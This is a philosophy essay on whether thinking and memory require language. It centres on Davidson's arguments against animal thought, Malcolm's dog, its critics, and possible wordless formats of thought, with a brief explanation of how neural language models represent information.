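# Non-verbal thought and memory, and what they imply for representations in neural networks

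## What it means to say that thought or memory needs words

Philosophers have long disputed whether thinking depends on language. Plato has Socrates describe thinking as a talk that the soul has with itself. Preston's *Introduction* to a collection on thought and language calls the tradition that followed "lingualism", the view that thought always takes place "in" language. Kompa (2023), in *Inner Speech and ‘Pure’ Thought*, contrasts Plato with Augustine, who held that people think in a mental language that is not English, Latin or any other natural language. The dispute extends to memory, and more recently to artificial neural networks, some of which take in and produce words but compute with numbers in between.

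A chess player studies a position, sees that moving her knight would leave the queen undefended, and moves a bishop instead. She has said nothing, even silently. On the train home she pictures her opponent's face, again without words. *Working memory in chess* (Robbins, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) reports experiments relevant to her choice of move. Players of widely varying strength briefly saw positions from master games and then tried to recall them. Preventing the players from silently rehearsing words had no effect, but a keypad task that occupied their visual and spatial memory made recall worse. The results were similar when players had to choose moves in tactical positions.

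So silent rehearsal does not seem to matter much in chess. But the players could presumably all speak, most people learn the rules from someone who explains them, and language might contribute to thinking in ways that blocking rehearsal does not affect. The claim that a chess player needs language could mean any of three things.

### Possession, medium and acquisition

The *possession claim* holds that only a creature with a language can have thoughts, or memories, at all. The *medium claim* concerns how the thinking gets done: people think, or remember, in words, so that the sentences running through someone's head are the thinking itself. According to the *acquisition claim*, some thoughts or memories become possible only through learning a language, whatever medium they later use. A language, in all three, is a natural one such as English or American Sign Language, and *verbal* means in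 the words of such a language, whether a person speaks, signs or writes them or only rehearses them silently. (Many theorists also suppose an inner "language of thought", a system of symbols with sentence-like structure that nobody speaks. Thinking in that would not be verbal.)

The acquisition claim is the easiest to accept on its own. Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, points out that someone deprived of language would in practice never acquire the concepts of an electron, a neutrino or DNA, which took scientists years of joint work to develop. This could be true even if a physicist can solve a problem about electrons by picturing a diagram and an ape can keep track of who has groomed whom, in which case the other two claims would be false.

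Suppose that adult humans do all their planning in silent sentences, while chimpanzees plan in images. Suppose also that children plan in images until they learn to talk, and that switching to sentences perhaps makes them faster but gives them no thoughts they couldn't have had before. The medium claim is then true of adult planning, even though creatures without words can think and language has made no new thoughts possible. A medium claim about every possible thinker would imply the possession claim, but recent defenders rarely go that far. Carruthers (1996) argued only that much of conscious human thinking takes place in natural-language sentences. His later version concerns how information from specialised mental systems is combined, which he presents as a fact about how human minds happen to work. The essay *Talking to Ourselves* makes a still narrower claim, that inner speech is the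 sole medium for certain abstract concepts, such as those of whole numbers.

The possession claim, that nothing without a language can think, is harder to isolate because it implies an acquisition claim about humans. Humans have to learn their languages, so if thinking requires a language, human thinking starts with language learning. The possession claim could hold without the acquisition claim for an imaginary creature that hatches already knowing a language. Even if it thought only in pictures, a philosopher could still maintain that it has thoughts only because it can speak, on the ground that only speech settles exactly which thought a creature has.

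People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. For example, children with more advanced language tend to do better on false-belief tasks, in which a child must work out what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Carruthers objects that such findings show at most that children need language to develop this ability, not that they reason about other minds in words. Children learn a great deal through language, so a child who talks late will learn many things late, whatever medium the child reasons in. (A correlation alone does not strictly show even that language is necessary, since some third factor might speed up both.) Similarly, if an adult loses language through brain damage and goes on reasoning, this counts against the medium claim but not the acquisition claim. It counts against the possession claim only if having once had a language is not enough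 to satisfy that claim.

The inner voice can lead to the same kind of mistake. *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) describes inner speech as the silent conversation many people report having with themselves. On some measures it is very common. In studies by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, cited by Carruthers, volunteers wore headphones and noted what was passing through their minds whenever a bleep sounded. Ordinary participants reported inner speech at between 7% and 80% of the bleeps, and most reported it at more than half. The samples were small, and Carruthers accepts that people might be reporting what they assume thinking must be like.

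Even perfectly accurate reports would not settle the medium claim, because inner speech could be related to thought in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) distinguishes the views that inner speech expresses thoughts, that it aids thinking, and that it sometimes is thinking. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds a version of the first view. He thinks people hear in their heads the sound structure linked to a thought, while the thought itself runs unconsciously in another medium. Someone adding two long numbers in their head may inwardly say "six" to remember a digit for a later step. The philosopher Wade Munroe argues that only the sound of the word stays in memory, so the person has to interpret it again when they need the digit, and that inner speech is therefore essential to the calculation. He may be right, but a 6 pencilled in the margin would serve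 the same purpose, and few people would call the pencil mark a thought.

### What a thought is about, and what carries it

The medium claim relies on a distinction between *content*, which is what a thought, memory or other state is about and what it represents as true, and *vehicle*, which is the physical or computational item that carries the content. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure whose causal powers produce behaviour.

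An English sentence can express the fact that a river lies north of a mountain, and so can a German sentence that shares no word with it. A map can show the same fact by the position of two marks. A walker who knows the valley also represents it, presumably in a pattern of activity among her brain cells, which need not look like a sentence or a map. These vehicles share the same content but behave very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that moving the mountain farther north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to the oasis. Changing "15 km" to "20 km" in a sentence alters no other sentence until somebody draws the inference. However, the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves the number and shape of the lakes open, which a map cannot easily do. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025)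 discusses such differences in what a vehicle makes easy to compute as part of its format.

A vehicle with a content is a *representation*. A representation stands for something, the system that contains it uses it as standing for that thing, and it can be wrong. A scrub jay misled about where its food is hidden has a false representation in this sense. The rings of a tree match the tree's age fairly well, but, as Martínez notes, nothing in the tree uses them. They therefore represent nothing to the tree, though a forester can learn its age from them.

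The medium claim is about the vehicles of thought, and what a person can report afterwards is poor evidence about those. Carruthers asks what shape the capital letter A encloses. Most people seem to need a visual image of the letter to find the answer, but they give it in words, "a triangle". The thought was *verbalizable*, meaning that the thinker could put it into words, though its vehicle was probably an image. In the same way, the chess player can explain when asked that the knight move would have lost the queen, but her fluent explanation does not show that she had been thinking in sentences. Some contents are also harder to put into words than others. Few people could describe a remembered face so exactly that a stranger would pick it out of a crowd. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, the speaker seems to have the thought already, although Preston remarks that a believer in a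 language of thought can explain this as a failure of translation out of the inner language.

A belief can last much longer than any episode of thinking about it. In an example from the same Stanford entry on belief, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs and tells a ten-year-old daughter. Kai still believed it during the days in between. That is a *standing belief*, whereas the recollection during the video is a passing episode. The medium claim is most plausible about episodes, which can at least sound like speech. Nobody silently recites everything they believe, so a medium claim about standing beliefs would have to mean that people store them as sentences, and introspection can't show whether they do. Some philosophers doubt that a standing belief needs any stored vehicle. On their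 view, to believe something is just to be disposed to act, infer and feel surprise in the appropriate ways.

### Kinds of memory

Kai's snails are also an example of memory, but of only one kind. Psychologists and philosophers distinguish several kinds, and language might matter more to some than to others. *Skill memory*, or procedural memory, is what a person uses to ride a bicycle, and someone can have it without being able to state what they know. *Fact memory*, or semantic memory, is memory for facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. *Episodic memory* is memory of a particular event in one's own past, such as giving a talk in Budapest. *Short-term holding* keeps a few items available for seconds at a time. Psychologists call this working memory when the person also manipulates the items, as in the arithmetic above or in looking two moves ahead at chess.

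Fact memory and episodic memory are harder to tell apart than the Budapest examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes someone who remembers visiting the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him about it. His memory is about his own past, but it is still a memory of a fact. It also illustrates the acquisition claim, because he would not have it without his parents' words, even though he may now picture the visit without any words. Psychologists group fact and episodic memory together as "declarative" memory. The usual criterion is that the person could, at least in principle, bring the content to consciousness, so the chess player's memory of a face qualifies whether or not she can describe it. Saying "I remember" is not enough to show that someone remembers, since a person can say it sincerely and be mistaken.

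### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a large calculation whose details come from training instead of from a programmer. A *language model* is a network that learns to predict text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its *weights*, adds up the results, applies some further simple operations and passes new lists to the next layer. The list that the network computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*, which may contain thousands of numbers in a large model. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer also uses the activations for earlier tokens, so the activation for "bank" can differ after "river" and after "savings".

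During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction for the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual one more probable. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, the model can continue almost any passage. Developers usually train it further on examples or ratings of good answers. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, and the model computes new activations for each input.

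To produce a word, the model takes the final activation for the last token so far. Call this list *h*. The model also has a list of weights *u* for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies *h* by each *u*, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives every token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The river lies", *h* is just (2, 1), and the vocabulary contains three tokens: "north" with weights (1, 0), "east" with (0, 1) and "south" with (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A model can therefore write out intermediate steps and use them in later calculations, as a person does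 when doing sums on paper.

Between the input and output words, a network's vehicles are activations, which are lists of numbers and no more verbal than the activity in the walker's brain. But the fact that its vehicles are wordless doesn't show that the network represents anything other than words. The activation (2, 1) might represent only that "north" is the likely next token, and nothing about rivers.

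## The arguments that a creature without language cannot think

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the best-known modern defence of the possession claim, that only a creature with a language can have thoughts at all. He made it in two short papers, *Thought and Talk* (1975), translated into Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013), and *Rational Animals* (1982). In *Thought without Language* (1997), the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz lists Davidson among the philosophers who have put severe restrictions on thought without language, and quotes his thesis that a thinker must be "an interpreter of the speech of another".

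Davidson uses "thoughts" to mean *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, hoping, fearing or intending that something is so. He does not hold that thinking is silent speech, and he allows that people can have thoughts they cannot find words for, or for which no words exist, so he is not defending the medium claim. He would not consider an inner language of thought enough for having thoughts either, because nobody uses such a language to talk to anyone else. In a footnote to *Rational Animals*, he says he gave at least ten talks titled "Why Animals Can't Think", and adds that he sees no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

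### Malcolm's dog and Wittgenstein's question

Both papers discuss a story by Norman Malcolm (1911–1990), an American philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree.

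Malcolm told the story in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972–73), where he disputed Descartes's view that animals do not think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm*, he believed that philosophers typically go wrong by forgetting how people use words in ordinary life. Ordinary usage supports saying that the dog thinks, since people do say such things about dogs, and Malcolm thought that someone who said it here would almost surely be right.

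Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. A woman who walks into a glass door thought the way was clear, or she would have stopped, but the thought that it was clear may never have crossed her mind. As Davidson reports the distinction, a creature thinks that the cat is up the tree if it is aware that the cat is up the tree, and it has the thought if it is also aware of being aware of this. Malcolm held that only having the thought requires language, so his dog can think that the cat is up the oak, although the thought cannot occur to it.

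Wittgenstein had drawn a different line. In section 650 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he observes that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow. Near the start of Part II, he allows that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. He then asks what the dog cannot do.

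A dog that pricks up its ears and runs to the door shows that it expects someone now, but it is hard to think of anything it could do on Monday to show that it expected its master on Wednesday rather than Tuesday or Thursday. Even a dog that learned to go to the door every second evening would show only that it expected him on the evenings it went. A person can say "Wednesday" or put a cross on a calendar. Murphy's teaching note *Donald Davidson* suggests reading *Rational Animals* as an explanation and defence of the remark about tomorrow. But Wittgenstein's question doesn't cast doubt on the dog's belief about the door. Davidson goes much further and denies that the dog has even the belief about the oak.

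### The argument from the network of beliefs

Davidson adds to the story that the oak is the oldest tree in view and the same tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog then believe that the cat is up the oldest tree, or that it is up the same tree as last time? A person could believe one of these things without believing the others, even though all the descriptions fit the same tree. Philosophers call reports of belief *opaque* because replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can make a true report false. *Thought and Talk* gives a similar example. A dog knows that its master is home, but does it know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home, when all three are the same man? Davidson writes that we have no real idea how to decide such questions, or how to make sense of them.

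He thinks that what gives such questions an answer, in the case of people, is everything else they believe. Someone who believes something about a tree, as a tree, will also believe that trees grow, that they need soil and water, that they have leaves or needles, or that they burn. No particular item on the list is compulsory, but somebody who believed none of these things would not be thinking about trees. Even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person has to believe that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object. Davidson does not number his steps, but they come to this:

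1. Every thought depends on beliefs, and a belief has its particular content only through its place among many other beliefs, most of them true.
2. A creature has so many connected beliefs only if its actual and potential behaviour forms a correspondingly complex pattern.
3. Only a creature with a language behaves in such a pattern.
4. Therefore a creature without a language has no thoughts.

In moving from beliefs to behaviour, Davidson assumes only that an observer can, in favourable conditions, tell what a creature believes from what it does and would do. If no amount of watching could reveal the beliefs about trees that the dog would need, he sees no reason to suppose that the dog has them. This assumption is weaker than behaviourism, the view that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in certain ways, which Davidson rejects.

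#### When no words fit

One response to the questions about the oak is that they show how poorly English describes dogs' thoughts. Stephen Stich discussed this difficulty in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). A dog that digs up a bone appears to have a belief about it, but the dog knows nothing of skeletons and can hardly have the human concept of a bone, so no English sentence seems to give the content of its belief exactly. Stich thought that the ordinary notion of belief therefore gives us reason both to attribute beliefs to animals and to deny that they have them. Animals have states that combine with their desires and perceptions to produce behaviour, much as beliefs do in people. But a belief is also a belief *that* something is so, and nobody can say exactly what the dog believes.

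Jacob Beck, in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), argued that the best explanation for why we can't put animals' thoughts into words is probably their format. An animal's mental state may have real content in a format so unlike a sentence that any sentence we use to describe it adds or leaves out something. Similarly, a map that shows a river north of a mountain doesn't distinguish between the river being north of the mountain and the mountain being south of the river, but it can still be wrong about where the river runs. In the same way, the dog could be wrong about the cat, even though neither "that oak" nor "the oldest tree in sight" captures how it represents the tree.

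So the failure to find the right words does not show that there is no content. Davidson can hardly disagree, since he accepts that people have thoughts for which no words exist. But his claim that nothing the dog does would favour one description of its thought over another seems too strong. Suppose a dog greets its owner happily every evening, but growls at him when he comes in wearing a diving mask, until he speaks. The dog treats its owner as a stranger while he is masked and silent, so its behaviour distinguishes two ways of picking out the same man. This is the kind of difference that makes reports of belief opaque. The dog's inability to distinguish Mr Smith from the president of the bank does not show that it makes no distinctions of its own.

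Davidson considers a looser reading of the report about the dog, on which the dog believes of that particular tree that the cat went up it. "Oak tree" is then the speaker's description, and the dog need not know what an oak is. He replies that the dog must still be able to pick out the tree somehow, and he asks what description would suit the dog. But a creature can pick something out without describing it. The dog has its paws on the trunk, and it can presumably keep track of that tree by sight and smell if it runs round to the other side. Its belief may not require any other way of picking out the tree.

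He raises a similar problem about choice in *Thought and Talk*. Someone who takes an apple instead of a pear might be choosing what is on the left, what is red, what they saw first or what they think costs more. Davidson grants that repeated tests make some of these readings more plausible than others, but he doubts that they could settle when the person takes two objects of choice to be the same. An experimenter can do much of this testing with an animal by swapping the sides or painting the fruit. Some ambiguity will remain, as it does to some degree with people, and Davidson accepts that more than one scheme of interpretation can fit everything a speaker says and does.

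#### Whether the network has to be verbal

The premise that beliefs depend on other beliefs is plausible even for dogs. If the dog barked at the oak whether or not it had chased a cat, and kept barking while the cat sat in full view on the lawn, nobody would say it believed the cat was in the oak. Attributing the belief is reasonable because the dog's state connects with others: that cats run from dogs, that a cat that has gone up a tree is probably still there a minute later, and that a cat on the lawn is not in the oak.

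A dog could have those connections without language. Its behavior would reveal them when someone varies the scene, for example by letting it see the cat jump down on the far side. Connections between representations also don't have to be inferences between sentences. The parts of a map are at least as closely linked as the sentences in a guidebook. Hans-Johann Glock, in "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), agrees with Davidson's emphasis on the connections between thoughts, but denies that they prevent animals from having simple thoughts.

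Davidson admits that no fixed list of beliefs is necessary, which also makes it hard for him to deny that a dog has beliefs. A three-year-old may know trees only as tall things that people climb and that drop leaves. If the child's few beliefs are enough, Davidson needs to explain why a dog's few are not, and he cannot point to a crucial belief that the dog lacks. He raises the same doubt about adults, asking whether the ancients who supposedly thought the earth was flat had a belief about *this* earth, when they did not know that it was one of several large, cold, solid bodies circling a hot star. He leaves the question open and says he only needs to shake the reader's confidence. I suspect most readers remain confident, and a reader who is sure that the ancients were wrong about the earth has accepted that someone can think about a thing while missing much of what identifies it for us.

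The argument is stronger for thoughts with a complicated logical structure. Davidson notes that it is difficult to say what would distinguish a speechless creature's belief that all things of some kind are dangerous from a set of beliefs about particular ones. How the creature treats an unfamiliar cat, for example, may reveal something about whether it believes that all cats are dangerous. It is harder still to find behaviour that would express a conditional thought, and no obvious behaviour short of speech would reveal the hope that everyone is loved by someone.

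#### Dogs and missiles

People constantly explain what dogs do in terms of what the dogs want and believe. Davidson agrees that this method works, for frogs as well as dogs, and that nobody has a general and practical alternative. He replies that an observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain the path of one than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. The observer might be justified in supposing this but would still be wrong.

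Fellows defends the same position in *Animal Belief* with the example of a dog, Fido, who rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic. Fellows accepts that the best explanation may be that Fido at first believed there was a bone on the lawn, but treats talk of the dog's beliefs as a useful way of explaining its behaviour and denies that Fido literally had this belief.

The missile example shows that an explanation can be useful without being true, but not that the explanation of the dog is untrue. Davidson knows that the missile turns as it does because its designers had the relevant beliefs and desires, so he can drop the explanation about what the missile wants. The dog has no designer to appeal to. Davidson acknowledges this difference, and also that many animals behave far more like people than missiles do. He says that to make his case he needs to identify something that thought requires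 and that only language can supply.

Davidson does not yet claim to have an argument that thought requires language. In *Rational Animals* he concedes that the points about the network of beliefs suggest only that there probably cannot be *much* thought without language. In *Thought and Talk* he says that they are not an argument. At best, they show that without speech the evidence will always leave several accounts of a creature's beliefs equally justified. He allows that this may be all anyone can say against thoughts in creatures that do not speak, but he thinks there is more to say.

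### The argument from the concept of belief

What language supplies, according to Davidson, is the idea of being wrong. His main argument runs as follows:

1. A creature has thoughts only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. Therefore a creature has thoughts only if it has a language.

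For Davidson, having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief can be true or false, and that how things are does not depend on what one believes. He holds that nobody can have any beliefs without having some beliefs about beliefs, though he does not mean that thinkers are always watching themselves think. Malcolm thought that some creatures without language can think, but that only creatures with language have the concept of a thought. Davidson denies that a creature can think without having that concept.

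*Thought and Talk* briefly argues that a believer needs the concept of belief because nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken. Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) describes the requirement as a concept of error, where the creature is mistaken by its own standards. Many animals find their way about and tell useful things from harmful ones, but on Davidson's view these abilities do not amount to thought.

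Murphy's note illustrates the idea with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp. Male wasps spread its pollen when they try to mate with it. Murphy suggests that the wasp makes no mistake, because it just does what it does, whereas a man who embraced a plant shaped like a woman might have had a false belief about it. This is persuasive about the wasp if nothing it learns later would change its behavior. But it does not show that the man also needs the concept of belief. He may differ from the wasp only in that he expected a woman and stops when he finds a plant.

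#### Surprise

*Rational Animals* supports the second premise with the case of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson argues that surprise requires a contrast between what one believed and what one now comes to believe, whereas a loud bang can startle someone who had no particular beliefs beforehand. To be surprised, the man must come to believe that his earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, so he must have the concept of belief. Davidson also holds that having any beliefs at all requires a certain stock of them, and that anyone with that stock must be open to this kind of surprise.

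Donald Weiss proposed a test case in a reply to Malcolm. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, never meets another creature and has no language. Humans watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he puts an unfamiliar metal in the fire and finds that he cannot hammer it into shape. He tries again, more slowly, and fails. He paces, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

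Davidson complains that the description begs the question, but he concedes that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has reflective thoughts and beliefs. Since Arthur has nobody to talk to, Davidson has to say that Arthur was not surprised, however he behaved. Davidson can say so only if surprise requires the concept of belief and that concept requires language.

John Searle, in "Animal Minds" (1994), denied that a creature needs the concept of belief to correct its beliefs. If Malcolm's dog looks round, sees the cat in the next garden and runs after it, the dog had a belief about where the cat was, perceived something that conflicted with it, and changed its mind. To do this, the dog must be able to tell a situation in which its belief is satisfied from one in which it is not, but it only has to think about the cat, not about its belief. Glock also rejects Davidson's claim that believing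 requires the concept of belief.

The man with the coin could be surprised in two ways. In the first, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, feels the empty lining, and then believes there is no coin. The clash between what he expected and what he feels makes him stop and search. In the second, he also thinks, "I was wrong about the coin." Only this last thought is about a belief. The first kind of surprise is more than being startled, since it depends on what he expected, and it already explains the searching. Davidson says he is inclined to think every case of surprise includes a belief that a prior belief was false, though he does not insist on it. He does insist that believers must sometimes be surprised in the second way, but he gives no separate reason for that.

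Young children are also a problem for the premise. Three-year-olds talk, and they understand when a parent tells them what is and isn't in the cupboard, but most of them fail the standard false-belief tasks. If they fail because they don't yet have the concept of a false belief, they apparently have beliefs without it. A defender of Davidson could reply that the tasks are difficult for other reasons, or that young children have a rougher version of the concept.

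The second reply leads to a problem with the whole argument. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies distinguishes several things that "concept of belief" might mean, and concludes that the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them. If it does shift, the premises don't establish the conclusion. The shift might be between a modest sense and a more ambitious one. In the modest sense, having the concept means only noticing when an expectation fails. Perhaps every believer can do that, but so can a dog, without language. In the ambitious sense, it means being able to think of a belief as a state of mind that represents the world and may misrepresent it. Perhaps only speakers can do that, but there is little reason to require it of every believer.

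#### Triangulation

Davidson finds the third premise, that only a creature with a language can have the concept of belief, the hardest to defend. He argues that linguistic communication is enough to give someone the idea of objective truth. To understand what another person says, or even to disagree with her, I must be able to think about the same things she does, in a shared world that either of us could be wrong about. But he also needs to show that there is no other way to get the idea. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he writes, and adds that he has no idea how else a creature could come by it.

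In place of an argument he offers an analogy with surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in what direction an object lay, but not how far away it was. A person who can move about can look at it from two places and work out the distance. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains the geometry. The length of the line between the two places and the angles at its ends determine how far the object is from that line. If the baseline has length *b* and the lines of sight make angles α and β with it, the distance is

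*h* = *b* / (cot α + cot β)

An object seen at an angle of 45 degrees from both ends of a 100-metre baseline is 50 metres away from that baseline. Davidson suggests that two creatures get the idea of an objective world in a comparable way, by responding to the same object and to each other, with language as the baseline between them.

Murphy illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to treat the other's scream as it would treat the lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can observe this wrong response, and monkeys might in time develop a response to such errors. A monkey that had always lived alone could get into trouble by failing to recognise a lion, but on Davidson's view it could not realise that it had made a mistake.

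The example of the monkeys makes it easier to see how interacting with others could help a creature acquire the concept of error. It also raises a doubt about whether language is needed, since the monkeys notice and correct one another's responses with screams. If that is enough for the concept of error, a creature can have the concept without sentences, and so without what Davidson counts as a language. Otherwise, Davidson still has to explain what sentences add.

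The surveying analogy is also weak because a surveyor can take both measurements alone, by walking from one end of the baseline to the other. A solitary creature can likewise compare how a thing looked from a distance with how it turned out close up. For example, a stick that looked like a snake is still there when the animal gets nearer. The animal may only replace one response with another, without ever thinking of the earlier one as false, but Davidson has to show this and the analogy doesn't.

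Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, objects that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating with someone else, not that it must already have done so. If he is right, a lifetime of isolation would not by itself prevent Arthur from thinking. Davidson also expected triangulation to settle whether a creature's thoughts are about distant objects or about patterns of stimulation nearer to its senses, and Montminy argues that it does not. Another critical paper, *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's conclusion, that only communicators think, to constraints on an imagined interpreter who has to work out from scratch what a stranger means and believes. One can fairly ask whether a creature needs the same things in order to think that such an interpreter needs in order to understand it.

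Davidson also applied the requirement of a shared world to machines. Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. According to Cavell's summary, Davidson replied that such a test can show that the computer gets the syntax right, but not that it means anything by what it says. To find out whether it does, the interrogator would have to observe what in their shared surroundings causes its responses, and the machine would need a history of interacting with other speakers and with objects. By Davidson's standard, a machine could therefore produce faultless English without thinking.

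### Simple thoughts and proto-thoughts

Malcolm's position is one alternative to Davidson's that doesn't require holding that dogs think just as people do. Michael Dummett, who is better known for insisting that philosophers should study thought by way of language, offered another. In *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993) he described what he called *proto-thoughts*. A canoeist who sees another boat approaching may judge its speed, foresee where it will be and steer out of its way, in a moment and without words. Dummett took the vehicle of such thinking to be spatial images that the canoeist superimposes on the scene, and he thought that animals could do the same. But he held that proto-thoughts are always tied to what the creature is currently doing and perceiving. To think about the boat again over dinner, in his view, the canoeist needs full thoughts, which have language as their vehicle.

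Malcolm's dog fits this description. It has just chased the cat, the tree is in front of it, and its state is about where the cat is now. The restriction to the present is harder to apply to a scrub jay that flies off to food it buried out of sight days earlier. The jay is foraging, so its state still belongs to a current activity, but it cannot perceive the food. One could stretch the notion of a current activity to cover this, but the restriction might then mean very little. Whether to call proto-thoughts "thoughts" is partly a matter of terminology. The canoeist steers by her image of where the other boat will be, and the image can be wrong, so it is a representation whether or not we call it a thought.

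Glock takes an intermediate position, arguing that animals can have simple thoughts, but only those they can express without words. Wittgenstein suggests a similar limit with his example of a dog, which can show that it expects its master now but not that it expects him the day after tomorrow. The limit will move as people devise better tests, which seems right for a question about what particular animals can think. But Glock still needs to address the possibility that a creature might have a thought and no way of showing it. Davidson would not be troubled by this, because he takes thoughts to be the kind of thing an observer can in principle discover. A critic who does not share that assumption could treat Glock's limit as applying to what we can find out about animals, not to what they think.

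Davidson acknowledged in 1999 that we have many vocabularies for describing mindless nature and a mental vocabulary for describing thought and intentional action, but no way of describing what lies between them.

### How much the arguments still support

The network argument still supports a possession claim, but only about particular thoughts. Some contents depend on connections that a creature without language has no evident way to grasp. A dog cannot believe that the president of the bank is home, because being president of a bank is largely a matter of what people have said, signed and agreed to. It is less certain that a dog cannot think that someone will come the day after tomorrow, because a creature might conceivably have some way to count days without words. The same considerations support the acquisition claim for human beings, since children learn about banks and calendars mostly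 from people who talk to them. But these considerations give little reason to deny that Malcolm's dog had a belief about the cat.

If Davidson is right about the step he could not prove, nobody can come to think of a belief as true or false without learning to communicate. That would be an acquisition claim about thinking about thoughts. José Luis Bermúdez accepts a version of this restriction but thinks creatures without language can think about other things. To establish the full possession claim, Davidson also needs the premise that every believer has the concept of belief. A dog that leaves the oak as soon as it sees the cat elsewhere is a good reason to doubt that premise.

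Neither argument supports the medium claim, because Davidson requires a thinker to have a language but does not require each thought to use it. For the same reason, an adult who still reasons after aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, is not a clear counterexample to his view. He could answer that years of conversation before the injury gave the person's beliefs their content and gave the person the idea of error. He cannot say this of animals or of infants who have not yet learned a language, and he accepts that, on his view, they cannot think. *Rational Animals* opens by classing a week-old infant with a snail as creatures that are not rational.

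## What wordless thinking could consist of, and how far it could go

If Malcolm's dog believed that the cat was in the oak, its brain represented this in some form other than an English sentence. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several formats that a creature without words could think in. These formats combine their parts in different ways, so they differ in which inferences they make easy and which thoughts they cannot express. One mind may well use several. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend a language of thought but accept that minds also use images and other formats. They mention maps and vectors (lists of numbers, like a network's activations) among the possibilities.

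### A language of thought

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the medieval idea of a mental language in *The Language of Thought* (1975). This language, often called Mentalese, has words and sentences but presumably no sounds. On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, in a state that lets it support inferences and combine with desires to produce action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a thinker derives "Moby Dick is a mammal" from the sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". The thinker does not need another sentence stating the rule of inference, because their mental processes may simply conform to it.

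Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties that make a format language-like. Such a format has separate parts, so one can delete "square" from "pink square" and leave "pink". The parts keep their identity whatever role they play, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same John. The format applies predicates to subjects, has logical symbols such as NOT and OR, and supports automatic inference. Its symbols can also be abstract, so one can stand for bottles without specifying a shape or colour. A format can have some of these properties without the others, though Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six to occur together.

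A creature with such symbols could infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A", whatever A and B were about. It could also put one thought inside another, so it could perhaps hope that everyone is loved by someone, even if Davidson was right that its behaviour could not reveal this hope. It is hard to name anything that sentences made of these symbols could not express in principle, but they are clumsy with continuous detail. A sentence would have to list the colour of every tiny patch to describe a photograph fully.

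Fodor argued that the best theories in psychology already assume such symbols. His argument doesn't depend on speech. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, notes that the code might exist in chimpanzees, or in people who deny that they think in words. Fodor later doubted that it explains most thinking. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the thought that it's raining may lead a gardener in a dry spell to think "that's good", and a hiker in the mountains to think of turning back. The symbol is the same for both people, so a process that responds only to its form cannot explain the difference.

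### Maps

One traditional reason for believing in Mentalese is that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Maps have a similar property. The markers that show Boston north of New York can be rearranged to show New York north of Boston, and a cartographer can arrange the same few markers in unlimited ways. *Thinking with maps* (2007), by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, considers whether thought could take place in maps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answer is that much human thought could, though not all of it, and that a creature with sufficiently limited abilities could think entirely in maps.

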